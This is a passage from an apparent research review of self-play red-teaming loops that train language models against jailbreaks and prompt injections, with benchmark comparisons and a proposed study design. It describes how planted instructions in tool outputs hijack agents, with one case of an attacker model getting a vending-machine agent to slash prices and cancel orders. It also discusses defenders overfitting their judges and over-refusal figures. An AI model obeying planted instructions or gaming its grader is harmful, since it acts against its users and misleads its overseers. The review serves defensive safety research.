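Both SSP and DACE mix old attacks into each new batch, but they choose them differently.

SSP stores a prompt when the defender's reward on it falls below 0.5, and it also stores requests for which the attacker failed to write a working prompt. It then replays the items with the highest priority:

$$\text{priority}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

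where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the item has been replayed, and $N$ is the number of items in the pool. The first term favours hard items and the second favours rarely replayed ones. In practice the second term dominates. With 80 items in the pool, it is 2.96 for an item that has never been replayed and 2.09 after one replay, whereas stored prompts differ by at most 0.25 in the first term. Every new prompt therefore goes ahead of every replayed one, however dangerous the replayed one is.

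An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 3 on the judge's five-point scale, where 5 is the worst. The paper's tests count a score of 3 as a successful attack, so SSP can drop an attack as solved when those tests would still count it as successful.

DACE keeps a count of unsafe results $s$ and safe results $f$ for each attack, starting at 1 and 0. Each defender step then works as follows:

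1. The program estimates how dangerous each attack is. The estimate is a probability distribution with mean $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, and it is wide when there have been few tests.
2. It draws a random value from each distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest values, along with 64 new ones. A well-tested dangerous attack usually gets a high value, and an uncertain one sometimes does.
3. The defender answers each replayed attack four times. One unsafe answer is enough to add 1 to $s$; otherwise the program adds 1 to $f$.
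4. The program deletes an attack if its mean falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2.

At the start of each round, the program also multiplies all counts by 0.9, so old evidence loses weight and the attack becomes more likely to be tested again.

A new attack has a mean of 0.67. One safe result lowers the mean to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.4, at which point the program deletes the attack. An attack that works one time in five therefore has a 17% chance of being deleted at the first opportunity, because deletion requires eight safe answers in a row. In SSP, a single safe answer is enough, so the chance is 80%.

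### What each remedy contributes

The table shows *DACE*'s results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B with different parts removed. Old attacks are those archived around step 100, tested against the final defender.

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval | Grid coverage | Old attacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 | not reported | not reported |
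| DACE without replay pool | 16.0 | 90.0 | 30.5 | 99.1 | 24.5 |
| DACE without coverage reward | 15.0 | 92.4 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Full DACE | 6.8 | 94.0 | 36.0 | 100 | 7.3 |

Each part mainly fixes the problem it was designed for, and the parts work better together. The coverage reward lowers attack success by 8.2 points with the replay pool but only 3.3 without it. The defender learns little from replaying nearly identical attacks, and varied attacks help less if it later loses the defences it learned from them.

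Preparing the attacker mattered more than either remedy. When the attacker skipped its supervised warm-up, attack success was 30.1%, higher than MAGIC's. The ablations come from single runs, but repeated training suggests that the gap between DACE and MAGIC isn't luck. Over three runs each, attack success was between 6.2% and 7.6% for DACE and between 18.1% and 21.2% for MAGIC. The pool requires generating about 25% more answers per round.

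SSP's ablation shows a smaller effect. These are success rates averaged over six kinds of attack, in percent.

| Model | No defence | SSP without replay | SSP with random replay | Full SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-3-8B | 74.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Self-play without replay already achieves at least 96% of the total reduction. Replay then removes more than half of the remaining failures on two models and about a fifth on the third. SSP also did better when one model played both roles than when two separate models did, averaging 2.0% against 6.2% on Qwen. This result counts against the claim in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that sharing weights weakens the loop, at least for the defender.

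### Judges that see more progress than others do

MAGIC and DACE both used Qwen3Guard as the judge during training, and it also scored the ablations above. *DACE* then used two other judges to rescore the trained Qwen2.5-7B defenders. The figures are attack success rates on WildJailbreak, in percent.

| Judge | Starting model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 6.8 |
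| WildGuard | 86.3 | 56.8 | 46.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 40.1 | 26.2 | 25.7 |

DACE removed 90% of the starting model's failures according to the training judge, but 61% according to GPT-4o. The paper acknowledges that its near-zero failure rates do not hold under other judges, but says that its lead over MAGIC does. On this benchmark, whether the lead holds depends on the judge. It is 13 points under Qwen3Guard, 21 under WildGuard and only half a point under GPT-4o. On the five other sets of attacks, DACE leads by 0.3 to 6 points under GPT-4o. Nobody has rescored the ablations with another judge, so we don't know how many of the 8.2 points credited to the coverage reward would remain.

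These gaps look like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues describe, where the judge's score keeps improving after true quality has stopped improving. However, judges can also disagree because they apply different thresholds for failure. Even with GPT-4o as the only judge, DACE's failure rate on the same 320 plain requests was 12.2% under one set of grading instructions and 6.2% under another.

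Swapping the training judge is a better test. *DACE* repeated the whole training with WildGuard as the judge and scored the result with Qwen3Guard. Attack success was 7.4%, compared with 6.8% for the defender trained with Qwen3Guard. If the original defender had mainly learned Qwen3Guard's errors, the new one should have scored much worse. The original defender therefore seems to have exploited its judge only to a limited extent, although both judges are learned classifiers and may miss the same failures.

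A developer who relies on the training judge can also miss over-refusal. As judged by Qwen3Guard, the training judge, the share of harmless questions that MAGIC answered rose from 94.0% before training to 94.5% after. As judged by WildGuard, it fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, and as judged by GPT-4o, from 90.4% to 87.6%. The test has 250 questions, so these falls are equivalent to ten and seven extra refusals. The defender is still far from the equilibrium where it refuses everything.

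SSP training reduced its Qwen model's general ability. The model's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 84.8% to 78.0% on a programming test. The trained model also refused 25% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. That rate was lower than with rival defences, but *Be Your Own Red Teamer* gives no figure for the untrained model, so we can't tell how many of those refusals the training added.

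### Training the judge too

In Tan and colleagues' TriPlay-RL loop, the judge keeps learning from the votes of expert models. One group votes on whether each answer is safe, a second sorts the answers further, and the judge trains to predict the resulting label: unsafe, a bare refusal, or safe and helpful.

On 3,000 test answers, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter judge, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion one, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion one. The smallest judge was still wrong on 44% of the answers at the end, and the largest had little room to improve.

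This test can't establish Tan and colleagues' claim that their judge strongly resists exploitation, because the answers came from an unchanged Qwen3-8B model, not from a defender that had spent many rounds learning what the judge accepts. They also kept only answers on which two labelling methods agreed, which removes the borderline cases a defender would be most likely to exploit. Their ablations remove the diversity penalty, the extra defenders and the whole loop, but never the judge's training alone. TriPlay-RL therefore shows that a loop can run with a learning judge, but not that the judge's learning makes the defender safer. Tan and colleagues also warn that a closed loop may amplify the judge's errors over time.

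### A higher ceiling or a later plateau

A remedy might raise the level of safety a loop eventually reaches, or it might only help the loop keep improving for longer. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to run the loop with and without the remedy until both versions stopped improving. None of these studies did. DACE's ablations compare defenders after the same 300 steps, and SSP ran for only three iterations.

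The evidence suggests that DACE does more than briefly delay the attacker's slowdown. Between steps 150 and 300, DACE's attacker gained 4 points against unseen models while MAGIC's lost 30. But DACE's archive had filled all 120 cells by step 200, and its entropy rose only from 0.88 to 0.90 in the next 100 steps. Once the archive was full, the coverage reward could even out the attacker's use of known strategies but could not lead it to new ones. Attacks outside the grid can still enter the archive and train the defender, but they earn no coverage reward. The paper suggests adding cells but does not test this.

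SSP's pool stopped growing at about 80 items around step 75, apparently because new failures were arriving as fast as old ones left. Recent failures gradually replaced older ones, which supports this reading, so the constant pool size isn't a plateau in safety.

The defender does improve on attacks from outside the loop when scored by an independent judge, GPT-4o. Across five automated attacks and one set of unmodified requests, Qwen2.5-7B's average failure rate was 50.1% before training, 27.5% after MAGIC and 23.1% after DACE. On X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack, DACE's defender failed on 79.1% of the harmful goals, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC's. DACE's grid describes single prompts, so filling it more evenly gives the defender little practice with harm spread over a conversation.

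The coverage reward could also strengthen offline preference tuning. A developer could run DACE's attacker once, save an archive of attacks that covers the whole grid, and build a fixed set of preference pairs from it. Nobody has published a comparison between a model trained on such pairs and DACE's defender. If the model did nearly as well, the variety of the attacks would matter more than continued retraining, and offline tuning could provide much of the loop's advantage.

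## Production models and outside testers

Most of the loops discussed so far trained small open models for hours or days. In July 2026 OpenAI described a far larger one, built around an attacker model called GPT-Red, which helped train GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, so results now cover several consecutive releases, and some come from tests that OpenAI didn't design. OpenAI has not published a comparison between any of these models and a version trained by offline preference tuning.

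GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction to try to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. The model fails if it acts on the planted instruction, for instance by sending private data to a stranger. A simple program can often check for this, which leaves less room for a judge's errors than in the experiments on harmful answers. But OpenAI's attackers also learned to exploit ambiguities in the grading rules, so the check isn't foolproof.

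### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The paper *GPT-Red* sets out one step of self-play roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one defender from a pool.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, typically the output of a single tool, and gives the attacker a harmful goal.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
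4. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training exercises in browsing, email, coding and other work, with one spot in each opened to the attacker, so the supply of tasks grows as OpenAI trains its models to do more kinds of work. *GPT-Red* contrasts this breadth with earlier efforts, including the one in Google's 2025 account of defending Gemini, by Shi and colleagues. According to the paper, those efforts either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings.

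OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. According to the paper, no one has documented a larger safety training run.

Trying out attacks before submitting one helps an attacker considerably, even without training. In a separate test, OpenAI gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response before the next attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

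### Trained and frozen attackers

The experiment most relevant to the value of an adaptive attacker was much smaller than the production run. It used IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which the defender must follow a high-priority instruction despite a lower-priority message meant to make it break that instruction. The defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models, and the attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse.

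OpenAI compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained through self-play improved fastest and became the most robust, improving more or less steadily throughout the run. The benefit of a learning attacker was clearer here than in AdvGame, where training against a fixed attacker produced most of the same improvement.

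However, the held-out tests may have favoured self-play. The paper's direct-injection tests consist of six sets of attacks. Four came from runs with trained attackers, one combined attacks from several sources, and one came from people playing an online game. If the controlled study averaged over the same six, most of its test attacks came from trained attackers, which only one of the three defenders had faced in training. Training an attacker also takes more computation than using a frozen one, so runs of equal length would not use equal amounts. Since every defender learned from its own fresh answers, the study can't show how any of them would compare with offline tuning.

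During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. To see whether the attacker was improving or only adapting to the latest defender, OpenAI tested attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, whereas MAGIC's attacker had weakened late in training.

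One difference may be the number of opponents. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often fell into the same strategy collapse seen in smaller loops. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others. Adding defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine frozen defenders, OpenAI tested attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, so the attacker had not found a single trick that worked on all nine.

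Tan and colleagues had found a similar benefit with a few small defenders. This remedy is easy for a large developer to adopt because its older models already form a pool of varied opponents.

### A stronger attacker than the human competitors

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which people tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%, according to the announcement of *GPT-Red*. Some of that lead comes from being able to query the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks first. The paper warns that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

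Training seemed to matter most on difficult targets. On ten data-theft tasks that neither model had practised, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on harder ones that GPT-Red could still solve. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three goals, which were to sharply cut the price of an expensive item, have an expensive new product ordered and offered for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

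### What GPT-5.6 trained on

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 did not learn through self-play with it. OpenAI mixed these injections with a wide range of other tasks. It ranked one collection of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

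The production step therefore resembles the controlled study's frozen-attacker condition more than its self-play condition, although the production attacker had already been trained for a very long time before it was frozen. We can't assume that GPT-5.6 would improve steadily as the self-play defender did. GPT-5.6 also learned from rewards on its own new answers, so the step wasn't offline preference tuning.

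The loop still exists, but each round lasts a whole release. OpenAI trains an attacker against its existing models, then uses the attacks to train the next model, which gives the next attacker a harder target. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train every production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. By GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, the loop had gone through five or six rounds. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) already describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which the company used to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent.

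### OpenAI's own measurements

The biggest change is on one hard class of direct injection attacks, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This comparison comes closest to a before-and-after test of the whole programme, because GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. However, the models are several versions apart, and an early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack. On its hardest direct-injection benchmark, OpenAI reports six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, than for its best production model of four months earlier.

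OpenAI had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards with indirect injections in the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. These tests leave out a deployed product's other safeguards, so a real attacker should do worse. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by human competitors. One had been graded as a success, but inspection showed that the grade was wrong.

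Results were weaker on the material that OpenAI had kept furthest from training, which included the stronger half of the ranked attacks, whole datasets, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with broad access to tools. GPT-5.6's rate of resistance on these sets rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. On the worst set, nearly half the attacks still appeared to work, though OpenAI says that grading noise and ambiguous cases keep some of its tests from reaching 100%. These sets are more useful for detecting a plateau than those near 100%, because the next model has more room to improve on them.

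The gains also seem to have been limited to the attacks GPT-Red had trained on most. The paper says that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content past a model's refusals. An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), tested new ChatGPT versions of the model against multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt to its answers, and found that these versions did only about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and calls the jailbreak results directional, but they fit with Zheng and colleagues' multi-turn results, in which X-Teaming still worked on GPT-5.6-Luna more than half the time.

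The next release, GPT-6 Astra, was better at resisting both direct and indirect injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that average resistance to indirect injections in the GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, and the card describes that test as saturated. Astra also improved on multi-turn jailbreaks from attackers quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. It was better at handling harmful requests safely and at answering harmless ones, so the gains don't appear to come from extra refusals.

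None of these measurements gives the success rate of a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself. GPT-Red, the main attacker in the tests, had also written many of the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. It could adapt to GPT-5.6 during a test by querying it, but its training had ended before GPT-5.6 existed. This is a weakness because the SEAS results showed that a defender that resists older attackers can still fail often against a newer one.

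### The same models on Gray Swan's attacks

The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from a different source of attacks, working with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. Gray Swan ran further public competitions in 2026 and selected attacks that worked on many models. The score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

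In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks to compare its models with its competitors'. OpenAI later published Gray Swan's results for Astra on a larger set of 1,810. The table lists these results beside OpenAI's internal figures, all as attack success rates in percent.

| Attacks | Counting | Models compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard class of direct injection | per attempt | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 | 94.8 | 4.1 |
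| GPT-Red, indirect | per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

One round with little improvement is poor evidence that the loop has levelled off. GPT-5.6 was the first model to train on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, yet it was barely safer than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's attacks. The next release, Astra, cut the success rate of those attacks by more than two thirds. Multi-turn jailbreaks show the same sequence, with no clear gain at GPT-5.6 and an improvement at Astra.

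Astra's improvement over Sol was still much smaller on the outside test. Its failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's against GPT-Red, but only about 3 times lower against Gray Swan's attacks. The difference in counting doesn't seem to explain this. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Sol's 27.0% and Astra's 8.5% failure rates within 15 attempts would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which still differ by only a factor of 3.5.

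The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models suggests the same thing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Sol the least robust. On Gray Swan's attacks the order is reversed, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. We might see this reversal if all three models had learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack and Sol had generalised best to other styles, though nobody has tested that explanation.

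The outside figures also have problems. Anthropic, a direct competitor, measured GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. The Astra version that Gray Swan tested did have safeguards on, so the model's training may not account for all of the improvement. Gray Swan also used a fixed set of attacks that don't adapt to the model being tested.

### Average failures and repeated attempts

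A rate per attempt and a rate within 15 attempts can give quite different impressions of the same model. Suppose there are $n$ scenarios and a single attempt works in scenario $i$ with probability $q_i$. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within $k$ attempts, averaged over scenarios, is

$$S(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big]$$

Two models can each fail 1% of the time over 100 scenarios but differ in how much repeated attempts raise the risk. If a model fails 1% of the time in every scenario, someone with 15 attempts at each gets through in 14% of them. If it always fails in one scenario and never in the rest, 15 attempts are no better than one, and a developer could find and fix that single failure.

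Real models fall in between. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the risk were the same in every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20.0%, so the model must be much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. Repeated attempts still help the attacker. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

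Anthropic reports both kinds of figure for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each scenario. The results below are for models that reason before acting and have no extra safeguards.

| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, successful attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding, scenarios with any success | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
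| Computer use, successful attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use, scenarios with any success | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding, Opus 5 cut successful attempts by 92% but the number of breakable scenarios by only 43%. The second figure matters more against a patient attacker. Progress also isn't perfectly steady between releases, since Claude Sonnet 5, which came out before Opus 5, failed in only 7 of the 40 coding scenarios.

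Anthropic warns against relying on fixed tests, citing Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that defences that looked strong on such tests often failed against attackers that adapted to them. Anthropic's own coding test is only partly adaptive, because Shade was trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. As with GPT-Red, an attacker trained against the finished model could well do better.

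Some tests are no longer useful because the models pass them. Anthropic has retired one outside benchmark after its models scored near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If we treat those scenarios as a random sample, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The article also cites OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

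### How much of the improvement belongs to the loop

Anthropic's results make it harder to attribute OpenAI's to the self-improvement loop. On the smaller Gray Swan set, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, even though Sol had trained on attacks from the largest safety run on record. Anthropic already led in late 2025. On an earlier Gray Swan test, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attackers' success rates against Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, compared with up to 92% for GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-Red* names Anthropic among the developers that already reward their models for resisting attacks written by people, written by prompted models or found in real use. Whatever methods Anthropic used, a developer evidently doesn't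 need GPT-Red to reach a low failure rate.

OpenAI's successive models also differ in more than the attacker. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the data in its first stage of training to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. It has also strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse, including the classifiers around the model, at each launch since February 2026. A more capable model may also be better at recognizing that an instruction in a web page didn't come from its user. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train the same starting model three times, once with GPT-Red's attacks, once without them, and once on a fixed set of preference pairs built from them.

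OpenAI says that it also increased the computation from round to round as it trained progressively stronger attackers. If each new attacker takes far more computation than the last, failure rates that fall steadily from release to release could be levelling off when plotted against computation. OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, so outsiders can't make that plot.

The attacker may also stop finding enough to learn from. *GPT-Red* predicts a "flywheel" in which each more robust model gives the next attacker a better learning signal. MART suggests the opposite could happen, since its loop stopped when successful attacks became too rare. At a success rate of 3.77%, a thousand attempts produce about 38 successes, and at 0.21% they produce about two. GPT-Red is better placed than MART's attacker because it can refine an attack over many queries and often receives graded feedback on failed attempts.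 OpenAI also plans to train future versions more on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks, where successes should be easier to find. It says it hopes to keep pace with more capable models and attackers.

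## How to tell lasting growth from a temporary lead

OpenAI's releases can't show how much GPT-Red's attacks contributed, because too much else changed from one release to the next. The smaller studies control more variables, but they stop after a few rounds or leave out offline preference tuning. A decisive test would be to train copies of one starting model in several ways and compare the results at several budgets.

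### Five ways to spend the same budget

Five versions of the training, called arms, would cover the main explanations for a loop's lead. All five use the same starting model, loss, judge, mixture of general data, and schedule for updating the reference model.

| Arm | Attack prompts | Answers in the training data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | a frozen attacker's, collected once | the starting model's | one run |
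| More fixed data | the same source, but more of them as the budget grows | the starting model's | one run |
| The loop's data | everything the full loop collected | those of each successive model in the loop | one run from the starting model |
| Frozen attacker | new ones each round, from an attacker that doesn't learn | the current model's | repeated rounds |
| Full loop | new ones each round, from an attacker that keeps learning | the current model's | repeated rounds |

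Each of the safety studies above includes at most two of these arms. The fixed prompts should come from the frozen attacker, so that the offline arms don't do worse just because their prompts were undisguised.

The gap is the failure rate with more fixed data minus the failure rate of the full loop. Training the starting model once on the loop's data shows how much of this gap comes from better data and how much from training in sequence. Suppose that at a given budget the failure rate is 12% for the model trained on more fixed data, 7% for the model trained once on the loop's data, and 5% for the full loop. Better data then accounts for five of the seven percentage points, because the first two models differ only in their training data. The other two points come from training in sequence, where each batch trains the model whose failures produced it. If nearly all of the lead came from the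 data, a developer could run the loop once and train other models on the saved data.

The shuffling test by Tang and colleagues suggests that the starting model might learn little from the loop's later answers. A further run could check this by having the starting model write new answers to the loop's prompts. If this run did as well as the full loop, the prompts would be the valuable part of the loop.

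Comparing the full loop with the frozen-attacker arm shows how much the attacker's learning adds. Both attackers need the same preparation at the start, and the computation saved by not training the frozen one should go toward more attempts. *GPT-Red* makes this comparison but has no offline arm. Comparing the frozen-attacker arm with an arm that gets more fixed data shows what repeated retraining adds when the attacker stays the same.

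Comparing the two fixed-data arms shows whether offline tuning has stalled. As the budget grows, one arm uses it for extra passes and better settings, and the other uses it for new preference pairs. If new pairs still help, an online loop that has levelled off will lose its lead over offline tuning.

A test like this is feasible for small models. Liu and colleagues' longer runs on Llama took about 14 processor-hours, which we can treat as one unit of compute. If each arm runs three times and is tested at budgets of one, two, four and eight units, a loop can cover all four budgets in a single eight-unit run, but an offline arm needs a separate run for each, or 15 units. The total across all arms and repeats is 183 units, or about 2,600 processor-hours. Training a new attacker for one unit against each of the 60 resulting models adds about 840 processor-hours. For comparison, a single AdvGame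 run could use 768 processor-hours.

### Why three rounds are too few

Suppose that Loop A halves its failures every round, while Loop B approaches a floor of 4%. The failure rates below are invented percentages.

| Round | Loop A | Loop B | Difference in standard errors, with 400 prompts per loop | Prompts per loop for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 0 | – |
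| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 700 |

The calculation follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If loops A and B fail on shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

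After three rounds, the loops are 2.2 percentage points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points. A difference usually counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A study of this size would have about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference after three rounds and a 56% chance after four. A two- or three-round study therefore can't reliably distinguish the loop that keeps improving from the one that is about to stop.

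Testing both loops on the same prompts makes a difference between them easier to detect, because some prompts are hard for every model and that shared difficulty largely cancels out. If the two loops' failures have a correlation of 0.5, pairing shrinks the standard error enough that the difference after three rounds goes from 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors. Miller recommends paired comparison whenever possible. It is harder with adaptive attackers, which write different prompts for each model, but researchers can still pair results by the harmful request behind each prompt.

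Related prompts instead increase the standard error. Suppose the 400 prompts consist of 40 requests, each disguised in ten ways, and the success rates of any two disguises of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the difference after four rounds shrinks from 2.1 to 0.9 standard errors. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

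The formula is also unreliable when failures are rare. It gives a standard error of zero if a model fails on none of the prompts, as if the model were certainly safe. For their tests of harmful requests, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use Wilson intervals, which still give a sensible range when there are no failures. No failures in 50 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.1%, and none in 400 with a rate of up to 1.0%. Zheng and colleagues used as few as 50 requests to decide whether their loop continued.

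Five arms also allow ten pairwise comparisons, enough to make a false positive fairly likely. Researchers should name in advance the few comparisons that matter and correct for their number. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that makes this correction from a table of results for each test item. It also warns that the same model's score can differ between two evaluations by more than the published gap between two models.

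Showing that a loop has stopped improving takes much more data than showing that it has improved. A small test can easily miss a real gain, so a round without a significant gain is weak evidence of a plateau. If the true failure rate stays at 5%, researchers would need about 23,000 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of ruling out an improvement of half a percentage point with 95% confidence, or somewhat fewer with paired prompts.

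### One curve on two scales

Loop A appears to level off on a linear chart, even though it works equally well in every round. The table gives the height of each downward step on a linear chart and a logarithmic chart, both 10 centimetres tall. The linear chart runs from 0 to 40% and the logarithmic one from 1% to 100%.

| Round | Loop A, linear | Loop B, linear | Loop A, logarithmic | Loop B, logarithmic |
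|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 mm | 50 mm | 15 mm | 15 mm |
| 2 | 25 mm | 22 mm | 15 mm | 13 mm |
| 3 | 13 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm | 10 mm |
| 4 | 6 mm | 4 mm | 15 mm | 6 mm |

On the linear chart, both curves flatten and their last steps differ by only 2 millimetres. On the logarithmic chart, Loop A is a straight line and Loop B bends. But a logarithmic chart also magnifies noise at low failure rates. A fall from four failures in 400 prompts to two looks as large as a fall from 40% to 20%, although it could easily be due to chance. Error bars are therefore more important on this scale.

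Howe and colleagues use a similar scale to plot attack success over rounds of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself. Most of their models were classifiers, such as spam detectors, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from each training example, but smaller ones became robust with less computation. Which models look better would therefore depend on whether the results are plotted by round or by computation, which is a good reason to plot safety loops against the computing budget as well as the round number.

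Choosing whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio raises the same problem. Suppose adding fixed data to offline tuning cuts failures by a quarter for each round's worth of budget. The table compares offline tuning with both invented loops.

| Round | Failures with more fixed data | Loop A's lead, points | Loop B's lead, points | Ratio of failures, offline to Loop A | Ratio of failures, offline to Loop B |
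|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 12.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 11.9 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 12.7% | 10.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 3.8 | about 0 | 25.6 | 1.0 |

Measured in points, both loops' leads over offline tuning start to shrink after the second round. The ratio of offline tuning's failure rate to the loop's keeps growing for Loop A but peaks for Loop B, whose lead is gone by round eight. A study that stopped at round four would find that offline tuning fails more than twice as often as Loop B and might conclude that Loop B has a lasting advantage.

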